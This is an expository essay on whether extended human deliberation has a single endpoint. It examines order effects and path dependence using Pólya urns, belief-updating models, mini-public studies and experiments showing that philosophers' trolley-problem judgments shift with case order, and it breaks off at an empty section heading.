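# Path dependence and order effects in extended human deliberation

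## What would it mean for a deliberation to have a single endpoint?

Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against something before reaching a judgment, either alone or in a group discussion. Since the 1970s, researchers and governments have also organised mini-publics, in which groups of citizens, usually chosen at random, meet to study and discuss a public question. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 such exercises between 1979 and 2023 in 28 OECD member countries, with more than 80,000 participants. The endpoint of a deliberation is the set of opinions a person or group holds, or the recommendation they make, when it finishes.

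People who run mini-publics often treat the endpoint as a fact about the public and the question. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes of opinion after a weekend of discussion represent "the conclusions the public would reach" if it had the chance to learn and engage more. That wording implies that there is only one set of such conclusions. Yet changing the order of arguments, the participants or the facilitator might have led to different ones.

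The assumption that deliberation has a single endpoint also matters for idealised reflection, a hypothetical process in which people think with full information, ample time and no distorting pressures. Some philosophers propose to act on whatever conclusions this process would produce. If it could reach different conclusions, whoever simulates it would partly choose the conclusion by deciding what the simulated people hear first and whom they talk to.

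### How mini-publics work

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite them to a weekend event and send them a balanced briefing. At the event, participants alternate between small groups, each with a trained facilitator, and plenary sessions where they question experts. They then answer the original questionnaire again in private, and the group gives no verdict. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a large example, America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel in September 2019. The organisers assigned them at random to groups of about 13, which stayed together throughout. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event, and a control group of 844 people answered essentially the same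 questions without attending.

A citizens' assembly is slower and ends in a joint recommendation. Organisers commonly recruit members through a civic lottery, a term coined by the Canadian organisation MASS LBP. They post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to random addresses, then draw members at random from those who accept, in proportions that match the population. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, gives OECD averages of 90 members and about 19 meeting days over 11 months. Members first hear from experts, interest groups and affected people, and can usually ask for more witnesses. They then discuss the options in facilitated small groups, draft recommendations and vote on them, most often by majority, sometimes with a minority report. The Irish assembly of 2016–2018 considered five topics this way, including abortion, on which the government then called a referendum.

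Citizens' juries go through the same stages of learning, discussion and decision in less time. Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center developed the format in the United States in 1971, with 12 to 24 people who receive a briefing, hear witnesses over three to six consecutive days and give a collective conclusion. Canadian and Australian organisers use the same civic lottery but prefer groups of 36 to 45 and spread the meetings over several weekends, because they think people need time between meetings to learn. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends at least four full days for any process meant to produce informed recommendations. Deliberative polls last only 1.6 days on average, but their participants give opinions and don't have to produce a text.

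### Convergence, agreement between runs, and correctness

The claim that deliberation leads to a single endpoint can mean that the members of a group come to agree with each other, or that the same process, run again, would reach the same conclusion. Often people also assume that the conclusion is the right one. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

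Convergence among participants is different from agreement between repeated deliberations. A deliberative poll could end with 60 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against every time it was repeated, so the runs would agree even though the participants had not converged. Conversely, one citizens' jury could end unanimously in favour while a second jury with the same witnesses ended unanimously against. If the question has a correct answer, one of those juries is wrong, so a process that is always correct must also give the same answer every time. But a process that always gives the same answer may not be correct, because a hundred juries could work from the same faulty briefing and repeat the same mistake.

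America in One Room shows the limits of a single run. Of the 47 proposals, 26 sharply divided Republicans and Democrats at the start, and on 20 of those the parties' average positions moved significantly closer together. The control group hardly moved, which is good reason to attribute the change to the weekend of deliberation and not to the news. But the comparison can't show whether a second weekend would have moved people as far, or in the same direction. The endpoint also depends on when opinions are measured, because ten months later participants had gone a good part of the way back to their old positions. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the public's recommendation is the judgment people hold while the issues are fresh. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the endpoint is people's position at one moment, which may not last.

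An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the sequence in which someone met the same material. Moreira et al. (2021) describe the simplest case in *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, where a person assigns one probability to a hypothesis after hearing two pieces of information and another after hearing them in reverse. A deliberation as a whole is path dependent if its endpoint depends on early or accidental steps whose effects later steps do not cancel. An order effect that fades by the end therefore does not make the deliberation path dependent.

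### The Pólya urn

The usual mathematical illustration of path dependence is an urn that George Pólya studied in the 1920s. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw rises to 2/3. After two draws the urn holds four balls. Three of them are red only if both draws were red, which has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the chance of only one red is also 1/3. Two reds can result from red then blue or blue then red, each with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of 1/3. The possible numbers of reds remain equally likely at every stage, as *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) notes. When the urn holds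 100 balls, the number of reds is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 99.

Within one run, though, the share of red settles down. The first draw moves it from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while a draw from an urn of 100 balls moves it by less than one percentage point. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) states the theorem that the share converges to a limit in every run (strictly, with probability one), and that the limit is random, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two urns with identical rules could therefore settle at 0.63 and 0.2. An observer who saw only the first, even for a million draws, might wrongly conclude that all such urns settle at 0.63.

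The early draws have the most influence on the final share. If the first ball is red, the final share of red exceeds one half in three runs out of four. Pemantle's theorem covers any starting numbers, but the starting contents also affect the outcome. With 50 balls of each colour, about 95 per cent of runs end with a red share between 0.4 and 0.6. If the analogy with opinion holds, early accidents should matter most on questions people have thought little about beforehand.

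Under a different rule, the long-run result may no longer depend on the start. In *Path Dependence* (2006), the political scientist Scott Page describes a Balancing Process, in which each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour. When 60 per cent of the balls are red, 60 per cent of draws add a blue ball, so red's share falls. In every run, that share ends at one half. The early draws still affect what happens next, so Page separates processes in which history shapes the next outcome from those in which it shapes the long-run result.

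Even a small opposing force is enough in principle to give a process a single endpoint. Suppose each draw from an urn adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. Pemantle reports that the share of each colour still goes to one half. If red has 60 per cent, a draw adds on average 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1 = 600.4 red balls out of 1,001, or 59.98 per cent, which is slightly below red's current share. But this pull is so weak that halving the average distance from one half requires multiplying the number of draws by roughly 10 to the power 150. A process may therefore have a single endpoint in theory and never come near it in any run that anyone could observe.

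Reinforcement can also be stronger than in Pólya's urn. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* covers rules under which the chance of drawing a colour depends on the number of its balls raised to some power. For a power between 0 and 1, the two colours end up with equal shares in every run. A power of 1 gives Pólya's urn, where any share is possible. With a power of 2, one colour eventually takes every further draw, but which colour does so is random, as in the case of the two unanimous juries.

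### Goodin's worry about conversation

The political theorist Robert Goodin applied the urn model to deliberation in *Innovating Democracy* (2008). The blog post *Problems with Deliberative and Allotted Decision-Making* (2012) quotes the passage at length. Goodin lists four features of a path-dependent process. Nobody can predict at the outset which end state it will reach, and the longer it runs, the harder it becomes to change course. Early accidents influence later choices instead of averaging out. The group may also lock in a worse result than one it passed over.

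Goodin then imagines a dozen people around a table who must answer a true-or-false question. Each has some private information and gives everyone else's view the same weight as their own. They announce their answers clockwise. The first says "false", and so does the second, whose information also favours "false". The third person's information favours "true", but the two earlier answers outweigh it, so the third also says "false". The fourth has heard three people say "false" and gives the same answer, as does everyone after. If they had gone counterclockwise, and the first two people in that direction had held information favouring "true", the group would have unanimously answered "true".

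The result arises because people report their conclusions and keep their evidence to themselves, not because anyone at this table is stubborn or biased. The fourth speaker takes the third "false" as new support, even though the information behind it pointed the other way. If all twelve had first shared their information, the speaking order would not have affected what the group knew. Real mini-publics ask for reasons as well as verdicts, so the example shows that conversation can be path dependent, but not how often it is.

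The urn also fits the table less well than Goodin's use of it suggests. Page points out that an urn that has yielded red, red, blue has the same contents as one that has yielded blue, red, red. Because only the tally matters, the urn is not path dependent on Page's stricter definition. Page calls this weaker property "phat dependence", an anagram of "path dependence" that keeps the letters but changes their order. At Goodin's table, reversing the order of the same twelve pieces of information changes the answer, so this is a true order effect.

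How much this should trouble someone depends on what they want from deliberation. *Problems with Deliberative and Allotted Decision-Making* observes that it is a minor matter for democrats who value a fair procedure whatever its result, but a serious one for those who value deliberation because it finds good answers. One commenter on the post asks how citizens who were not in the room could count as consenting to both outcomes. Another answers that consistency between panels has no value in itself so long as the policies are good.

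### Telling the causes apart

Two runs of a deliberation on the same question can differ because of order, the facilitator, the starting composition (who is in the group and what they think before discussion begins) or chance. Testing for each of these causes requires a different comparison.

| Possible cause | What the researcher varies | What the researcher keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The sequence of arguments, questions or speakers | Materials, facilitator, and the way of forming groups |
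| Facilitator | Who runs the discussion, with several groups for each facilitator | Materials, sequence, and the way of forming groups |
| Starting composition | The mix of people or of prior opinions | Materials, sequence and facilitator |
| Chance | Nothing | Everything under the researcher's control |

The last row is the baseline for the others. It covers parallel runs, which are separate runs of one process from the same or equivalent starting conditions. Without them, researchers can't tell how far two deliberations diverge when no one has changed anything. The same people can't take part twice because they remember the first discussion, so researchers randomly assign different people to each run. This makes the groups alike on average but never exactly alike.

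Comparisons that weren't designed to test for path dependence are hard to interpret. Goodin attributed differences among three deliberative polls on energy in Texas to the path dependence of small-group talk, but the polls had different participants, which could explain some or all of the differences. Comparing a citizens' jury with a planning cell, a German format whose small groups talk without facilitators, would not isolate the facilitator's effect either, because the formats also differ in how they present information.

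Small groups can finish far apart even if discussion had no effect, because chance can make them start far apart. Suppose the public divides evenly on a proposal, and an organiser draws groups of 13 at random. Before anyone has spoken, more than a quarter of the groups will have a majority of at least 9 to 4 on one side or the other. Among forty groups, about as many as America in One Room had, roughly one should start at 11 to 2 or beyond. Measuring each group's change from its own starting point removes part of the problem, but individuals also change their answers for reasons of their own, and a few such changes noticeably shift the average in a group of 13. *Deliberative Distortions?* notes that any one group may or may not polarise, or fall under the sway of a few members, whatever its discussion was like, so the study looks at the distribution across 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue,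 from 21 deliberative polls.

Studying many groups solves the problem of noise, but the small groups in a single deliberative poll all read the same briefing and question the same experts in the same plenary sessions. If all forty groups finished in the same place, that would be good evidence that the small-group talk is not path dependent, but it would not show where they would have finished with a different briefing.

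## Does the order of arguments change where one person ends up?

Every briefing puts some arguments before others. If their order alone can change what a reader concludes, a deliberation may have several possible endpoints before discussion begins. Psychologists usually test for order effects by giving people two opposing messages and reversing the order for half of them. A primacy effect means the first message has more influence on the final opinion, and a recency effect means the last one does.

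In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund proposed a law of primacy in persuasion, but later results didn't fit any single law. The encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* describes a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*, in which Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale examined the question. Many studies found primacy, others recency, and some neither.

### Miller and Campbell's mock trial

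Norman Miller and Donald Campbell suspected that timing explained some of the disagreement, and tested this in 1959. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited court transcripts from a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer into two blocks, one with all the plaintiff's material and one with all the defendant's. Half the participants received the plaintiff's case first, and half received the defendant's first. They received the second block either immediately or a week later, and gave their judgment either right after it or after another week.

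| Time between the two sides | Time before the judgment | Which side had more influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No clear difference |
| None | One week | The side presented first |
| One week | None | The side presented last |
| One week | One week | No clear difference |

Timing clearly mattered, but when Miller and Campbell tested what participants remembered, memory did not account for their opinions. Forgetting could produce a timing effect because people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Someone who hears the second side a week after the first and judges immediately has one fresh case and one faded one. If both cases are a week old, neither is fresher, and any advantage of coming first can appear. Part of the explanation may be that people accept a first message more readily.

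In a weekend deliberative poll, people hear both sides together and answer immediately, which resembles the condition in which order made no clear difference. Based on these results, a citizens' assembly that heard the two sides a week apart and voted right after the second would favour the second side.

### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of how people revise a belief as evidence arrives. According to *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, the model's main assumption is that people start from their current belief and adjust it, and that the same piece of contrary evidence reduces a strong belief more than a weak one.

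Let S be the belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and give each piece of evidence a strength between 0 and 1. In a simple version of the model:

- evidence against the claim lowers the belief by S × strength;
- evidence in favour raises it by (1 − S) × strength.

Suppose two people start at 0.5 and hear one argument in favour and one against, each of strength 0.6. The person who hears the favourable argument first rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, to 0.8, then falls by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.32. The person who hears the opposing argument first falls to 0.2, then rises by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.68. The first person now leans against the claim and the second leans in favour, although both heard the same two arguments. Someone who applied Bayes' rule to two independent and equally strong arguments would return to 0.5 in either order.

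The gap between these endpoints, 0.36, is the product of the two strengths, and this holds wherever the two people start. If the favourable argument has strength a and the opposing one strength b, hearing the favourable one first leads to (S + (1 − S)a)(1 − b). The reverse order leads to S(1 − b)(1 − a) + a, which is larger by a × b. Two arguments of strength 0.2 therefore leave a gap of only 0.04, so the model predicts large order effects mainly when strong arguments conflict.

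If both arguments favour the claim, order has no effect. The remaining doubt, 1 − S, shrinks to (1 − S)(1 − a)(1 − b), which is the same in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out this prediction for auditors, who receive their evidence piece by piece. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found recency when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the model predicts, and persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

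The full model can also produce primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency when people revise their belief after each conflicting item. People who wait until the end of a short, simple series may instead start from the first item and make one adjustment for all the others, which favours the first item. Complicated material should make people revise step by step again, which produces recency. In a long series, attention may decline, so that later items have less effect. If the second argument in the example had a strength of only 0.2, the person who heard the favourable argument first would end at 0.64 and the other at 0.36, each leaning towards the argument they heard first. With a strength of 0.375, both would return to 0.5.

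Primacy and recency have very different consequences for path dependence. In the model, each later argument that both people hear multiplies the gap between them by 1 minus its strength. One more argument of strength 0.6 would reduce the gap of 0.36 to 0.144, and five would reduce it to less than 0.004. The order of the first two arguments would then make almost no difference, though the last few arguments would still matter. Declining attention can make an early difference permanent. If the later arguments had strengths of 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and so on, about half of any early gap would remain however long the two people listened. Early draws have a lasting influence on the Pólya urn for a similar reason.

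### Careful thought and early answers

The order of arguments can affect people who think carefully about them as well as people who don't. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) report two experiments that varied both the order of opposing messages and the personal relevance of the topic. They expected the effect of order to depend on elaboration, meaning how much people think about the content of a message. The first message had more influence on the final judgment when conditions encouraged a lot of elaboration, and the second had more influence when conditions encouraged little.

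Careful thought therefore changed the direction of the order effect but did not remove it. Plausibly, people who think hard about the first message form a firm opinion and judge the second message in light of it. This is a problem for deliberation because mini-publics aim to make people think hard, and primacy could give the early steps of a deliberation a lasting effect.

Asking people for an opinion partway through may also affect where they end up. In three experiments with 1,124 supporters of homeopathy, researchers varied the order of two texts, one describing individual studies that found homeopathy effective and the other giving the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, participants rated their trust in research on homeopathy after each text. People who began with the favourable studies reported more trust after the first text, and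 more of them later said that homeopathy was not effective. The researchers suggest that people who had just declared their trust in the research found its overall conclusion harder to dismiss. In the third experiment, the order effect on belief did not occur when the researchers left out the question between the texts. Polling participants halfway through a deliberation might likewise influence their final views.

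### Moral dilemmas put to philosophers

Professional philosophers are a demanding test of order effects because they reason about arguments for a living and already know many of the standard cases. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested them with versions of the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

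*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. Among philosophers, 54 per cent rated the two actions the same if they saw Switch first, against 73 per cent if they saw Push first. The figures were 55 and 71 per cent for other academics, and 53 and 68 per cent for non-academics. A subgroup of 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a specialism or competence in ethics did no better, at 50 and 75 per cent. The study also found order effects of similar size across the groups for two other kinds of moral case.

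For a second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone saw Switch together with either Push or a new case, Drop, in which pulling a lever drops a person into the boxcar's path. The average ratings for all participants depended on which case came first:

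| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Presenting Push first moved the Switch rating a full point, from the good side of the scale's midpoint to slightly on the bad side. The order affected the Push rating much less. People who first condemned pushing someone tended to condemn flipping the switch as well, but people who first approved of flipping the switch seldom went on to approve of pushing. As a result, 45 per cent rated Push and Switch equally when Push came first, and only 24 per cent when Switch came first.

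*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a similar asymmetry in earlier research. It argues that order affects only judgments of actions people normally accept, and only when those actions come immediately after one they find unacceptable. The small but statistically significant shifts in Push and Drop suggest that "only" is slightly too strong. If the broad pattern holds, though, some judgments move more easily than others, so an organiser can't cancel order effects simply by giving each case equal time.

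Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked a random half of their participants to reflect on arguments on both sides, other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the others. Reflection reduced the share of people who rated the two cases equally from 54 to 39 per cent, but it did not detectably reduce the order effect.

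Philosophers who reported familiarity with the cases, expertise on the issues or a stable prior opinion showed no smaller order effects than other philosophers. Among ethics specialists, 26 per cent rated the cases equally when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent for the remaining philosophers. The larger shift among specialists could be due to chance, as could a slight tendency for philosophers as a whole to show smaller order effects than other academics. The experiment was large enough to make a big advantage for philosophers unlikely, but its comparisons between kinds of philosopher were less precise.

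The same questionnaire included a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, with hundreds of lives at risk. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the outcomes in their first problem were given as deaths, compared with 32 per cent when they were given as lives saved, although the numbers were equivalent. Participants then read a second problem with the opposite wording, and their answers shifted towards those that the first wording encouraged. Knowing about the bias evidently didn't remove it, since 62 per cent of the philosophers said they were already familiar with effects of this kind.

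### From cases to principles

Order matters more for longer reasoning if people build general principles on the judgments it has influenced than if it changes only a questionnaire rating. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) describes how the first study tested this. After all the cases, participants answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. The doctrine gives a reason to judge Push more harshly than Switch.

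Of the philosophers who saw Switch before Push, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. The difference grew when Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took account of the order of another pair of cases, about whether luck affects blame. When both pairs were in the order that encouraged people to distinguish the cases, 70 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, but only 28 per cent did when both were reversed. Non-philosophers' endorsements showed no such pattern. Schwitzgebel suggests that the philosophers' skill lay partly in finding principles to justify judgments they had already made. If so, training could make the effect of a passing influence last longer, by giving people a theory to defend the judgment it produced.

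The 2015 study did not reproduce this result. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine at nearly the same rate in both orders, 59 per cent with Switch first and 62 per cent with Switch second. The two studies differed in that half of the philosophers in the 2015 study had been told to reflect, and its questionnaire contained different cases. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few to rule out a difference of 16 percentage points. Still, the larger study does not support the claim that the order of cases affects whether philosophers endorse this principle, and the most dramatic figure from 2012 needs a successful replication before anyone relies on it.

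This failure matters because the question about the doctrine was a strict test of order, and the ratings of individual cases were not. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood distinguish the effect of order from the effect of learning something along the way. A strict test of order measures opinion only after everyone has seen the same material. Participants rated the first case before seeing the second, so part of the change in later ratings could reflect learning. Schwitzgebel replies that experts are unlikely to learn anything important about a famous pair of cases from a short questionnaire. That is reasonable for the philosophers, but less so for people who had never encountered the trolley problem.

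### Are these the judgments people would stand by?

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds the 2012 results odd for another reason. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years could repeat a settled view, which shouldn't depend on which case came first that day. Rini argues that the order effects probably come from fleeting or uncertain reactions. Moral philosophers aim to build their theories on what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident and stable over time.

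Rini also points out that most philosophers may have been unaffected. On the doctrine of double effect, Rini estimates that order affected 42 per cent of philosophers and 34 per cent of ethics specialists. These figures are minimums because they come from comparing overall endorsement in the two orders. If order made some people more likely to endorse the doctrine and others less likely, the changes would partly cancel and the true share would be higher.

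The 2015 study answers part of Rini's objection, because the 40 per cent of philosophers who reported stable opinions on these issues showed order effects at least as large as the others did. But those philosophers may have been wrong about how stable their opinions were. Testing the same philosophers in both orders, months apart, would come closer to settling the matter.

Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends philosophers by arguing that using thought experiments well means considering them in their theoretical context and alongside related cases. A questionnaire that presents isolated stories prevents people from using much of that skill. The reflection instructions in the 2015 study gave participants slightly more opportunity to use it, but spending about a minute and a half alone with a case is very different from discussing it in a seminar.

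Later research on related biases gives a more mixed picture of expertise. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios in a fixed order and varied the framing. On their strict statistical criterion, framing affected philosophers in one scenario and laypeople in two. Overall, the effect was slightly smaller for philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance. They preregistered their tests, which makes selective reporting less likely, but because they studied wording, their results can't confirm the size of order effects. The results do suggest that susceptibility varies from case to case, even among experts.

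### What happens after the questionnaire

Almost all these experiments measure opinions after minutes of reading. Participants get no answers to their objections, and they don't return to the first argument with questions that the second one raised. Even Miller and Campbell, who spread their experiment over as much as two weeks, gave each side one uninterrupted turn. In a mini-public, participants may hear the same argument several times, from different people and in different orders, so it is hard to say which argument came first. These experiments were too short to show whether long discussion removes the early differences.

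A temporary order effect can have permanent consequences if a group votes while it lasts, because the vote becomes the recommendation even if members would have answered differently a week later. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are most relevant to such decisions, where people judge one case soon after another and nobody revisits the first judgment.

Over longer periods the evidence is thin. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggests that order may have influenced a whole field. Many moral philosophers think it is permissible to divert a trolley away from five people onto a side track that loops back toward them, where the trolley stops only because it hits one person. They first encountered such a case in a discussion built around the original trolley problem. Before showing undergraduates the original, Otsuka showed them a case like Push and then a looping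 case. A majority of those who gave an opinion judged killing the one person impermissible in both. Perhaps philosophers would have reached a different consensus if they had seen the cases in that order.

Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem. They found no strong relationship between the order of a paper's cases and the view its author defends. That is mild evidence against a lasting effect, but authors may choose an order that suits a conclusion they have already reached. The comparison also can't test Otsuka's suggestion directly, because these authors all inherited the same earlier debate.

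## Can speaking order matter when everyone reasons well?

The order effects that psychologists have found in auditors, students and philosophers look like mistakes, and one person who reasoned well and received all the evidence would avoid them. It is less clear that a group of good reasoners would, because its members hear each other's opinions as well as the evidence, and each opinion may already reflect what someone said earlier.

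### When order cannot matter

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how to revise a belief, is easiest to follow with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The weight of an item of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by this weight gives the new odds. Someone who starts at even odds and receives one item of weight 4 and another of weight 1/2 ends at odds of 1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2, a probability of 2/3, whichever item comes first.

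This result also holds for a group if its members share all their evidence, forget none of it, and allow for any connections between items. Suppose an eyewitness describes an accident, and a neighbour only repeats the eyewitness's account. If the account has a weight of 4, listeners should multiply the odds by 4 when they first hear it and by 1 when they hear it again, whoever speaks first. A listener who missed the connection would wrongly multiply by 16, but would do so in either order. In a discussion, however, the speaking order can determine who repeats whom.

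In *The Commutativity of Evidence*, Gardiner (2013) discusses the general principle that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. Gardiner argues that denying this principle would be radical, though it may have exceptions.

### When people report only their conclusions

Even perfect reasoners could go wrong at Goodin's table, where twelve people took turns announcing their answers but not their evidence. Suppose the odds of "true" start out even, and each person has private information that doubles those odds if it favours "true" and halves them if it favours "false". Anyone who finds the evidence balanced goes by their own information. After two answers of "false", the odds of "true" are 1/4. If the third person's information favours "true", it raises the odds only to 1/2, so they also say "false".

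A perfect reasoner speaking fourth would realise that the third person would have said "false" whatever their information, and would give that answer no weight. That leaves the odds at 1/4, so the fourth person also says "false", as does everyone after them. The third person's information never enters the discussion, and later speakers can't recover it however well they reason.

Suppose eight of the twelve pieces of information favour "true" and four favour "false". If everyone shared their information, the odds would be 16 to 1 for "true", whatever the speaking order. But if they announce only their answers, then in about 13 per cent of the possible speaking orders, everyone after a certain point says "false".

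### Uncertain evidence

Bayes' rule in its basic form assumes that a person becomes certain of whatever they learn. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases where learning only changes someone's confidence in a claim E to a new probability x. The new probability of any other claim H is then x times its old probability given E, plus (1 − x) times its old probability given that E is false. The order of such changes can matter. If someone puts the probability that a cloth is green at 0.8 after one glimpse and at 0.3 after another, they end with whichever figure came last.

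*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) examines what happens when these changes come from other people's opinions. A reader thinks candidate X has a 40 per cent chance of winning one seat and candidate Y a 50 per cent chance of winning another. The reader would put Y's chance at 75 per cent if X won and at a third if X lost. One newspaper column gives X 80 per cent, and another gives Y 60 per cent. If the reader averages their own estimate with each columnist's and applies Jeffrey's rule, Y's chance ends at about 59 per cent when the column on X comes first and 63 per cent when it comes second.

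Multiplying the odds removes the discrepancy. The reader's odds on X are 2/3 and the columnist's are 4, so the new odds are 8/3, a probability of about 73 per cent. After both columns, the reader gives X about 76 per cent and Y about 72 per cent, whichever column comes first. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among methods of combining two opinions that treat both people alike, have no sudden jumps and meet two other mild conditions, only multiplying the odds guarantees the same result in either order.

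A result can be independent of order and still be wrong. If two columnists both say 80 per cent because they read the same poll, multiplying their odds counts the poll twice. The columns in the example also stay the same whatever the reader does, but people in a discussion change their opinions before they speak.

### A small model of a discussion

Three people hold opinions of 1, 0.5 and 0 on a proposal, where 1 is full support and 0 full opposition. Each speaks once, and after each speech the listeners move halfway to the speaker's current view. If the supporter speaks first and the opponent last, their opinions change as follows:

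| Stage | Supporter | Undecided person | Opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the supporter speaks | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After the undecided person speaks | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| After the opponent speaks | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.625 | 0.69 |

The opponent has become a mild supporter by the time they speak. In the reverse order, the group average ends at 0.31 and all three people lean against the proposal.

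Gardiner gives a case in which moving halfway has the opposite effect. Anna thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a cinema is showing a certain film. She consults two friends she considers as likely to be right as she is. One puts the chance at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. If she meets the doubtful friend first, she moves to 0.3 and then to 0.6. If she meets the confident friend first, she moves to 0.7 and then to 0.4. The second friend's opinion counts most because averaging it in halves the weight of everything before it.

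The difference is that Anna's friends haven't spoken to each other. In the three-person discussion, the supporter's opinion has already influenced everything the others say. If all three instead read out opinions they had written down beforehand, the last speaker would have the advantage. The group average would end at 0.42 with the supporter first and 0.58 with the opponent first. Collecting written opinions before a discussion therefore wouldn't on its own remove the effect of order if people still adjusted their views after hearing each one.

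Multiplying odds doesn't remove the order effect either. Suppose the supporter starts at odds of 2 to 1 in favour, the undecided person at even odds and the opponent at 2 to 1 against, each based on separate evidence. Their evidence cancels out, so after pooling it they should all be at even odds. But if they speak in that order, and each listener multiplies their own odds by the speaker's current odds, they end at 8 to 1, 4 to 1 and 2 to 1 in favour. The supporter has counted their own evidence four times, because the others' odds already included it when they spoke.

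Gardiner considers whether people could avoid order effects by keeping track of who has influenced whom. In the averaging model, anyone who hears 0.75 from a person who has just moved halfway towards 1 can work out that this person started at 0.5. Once everyone knows all three starting opinions, they can settle on 0.5 whatever the speaking order. This works because the opinions are exact numbers and everyone knows how the others change their minds. It would fail at Goodin's table, where a person who answers "false" could have either kind of information.

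Even with exact numbers, the amount Anna has to track grows quickly, because she would need to know whom her friends had consulted and whom those people had consulted in turn. Gardiner objects that this is very unlike how people form beliefs. Members of a mini-public at least hear the same speeches, but they can't trace the conversations that shaped each person's opinion before the meeting.

### How much more the first speaker counts

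In *Anchoring in Deliberations*, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) studied a more general version of the averaging model. A group has to agree on a number, and its members speak in the same order in every round. If they regard each other as equally reliable, they move halfway toward each speaker's opinion. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that such a group eventually reaches a consensus, and that the earlier a member speaks, the more their starting opinion influences it.

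In this model, each speaker has exactly twice as much influence as the next. In the three-person discussion, the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so continuing in the same order would bring everyone to 0.71 rather than back to 0.5. In a group of twelve, the first speaker would have just over half of the influence and the last about one part in 4,000. Earlier speakers still have more influence if people give slightly more weight to themselves than to the speaker.

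Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also simulated groups whose members differ in reliability. Each member judges whether a speaker's reliability is high, medium or low, and gets better at this as the discussion continues. A listener moves three-quarters of the way towards the view of a speaker one grade above them and a quarter of the way towards that of a speaker one grade below. They fully adopt the view of a speaker two grades above them and ignore that of a speaker two grades below. The first speaker still had extra influence in many of these groups, including some in which everyone else was more reliable. Using finer grades of reliability weakened the effect when the first speaker was much less reliable than the others, but did not remove it.

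Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call these people boundedly rational and attribute the bias to the structure of the discussion, not to their cognitive limits. This is only partly convincing, because someone who moves halfway to a speaker who has just moved halfway to somebody else is counting the earlier opinion again, which breaks one of the conditions for Bayesian order-independence. The halfway rule also depends on the view that people should compromise when they disagree with someone equally likely to be right. Philosophers have severely criticised this view, though Justin (2025) defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

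### Speaking first compared with other advantages

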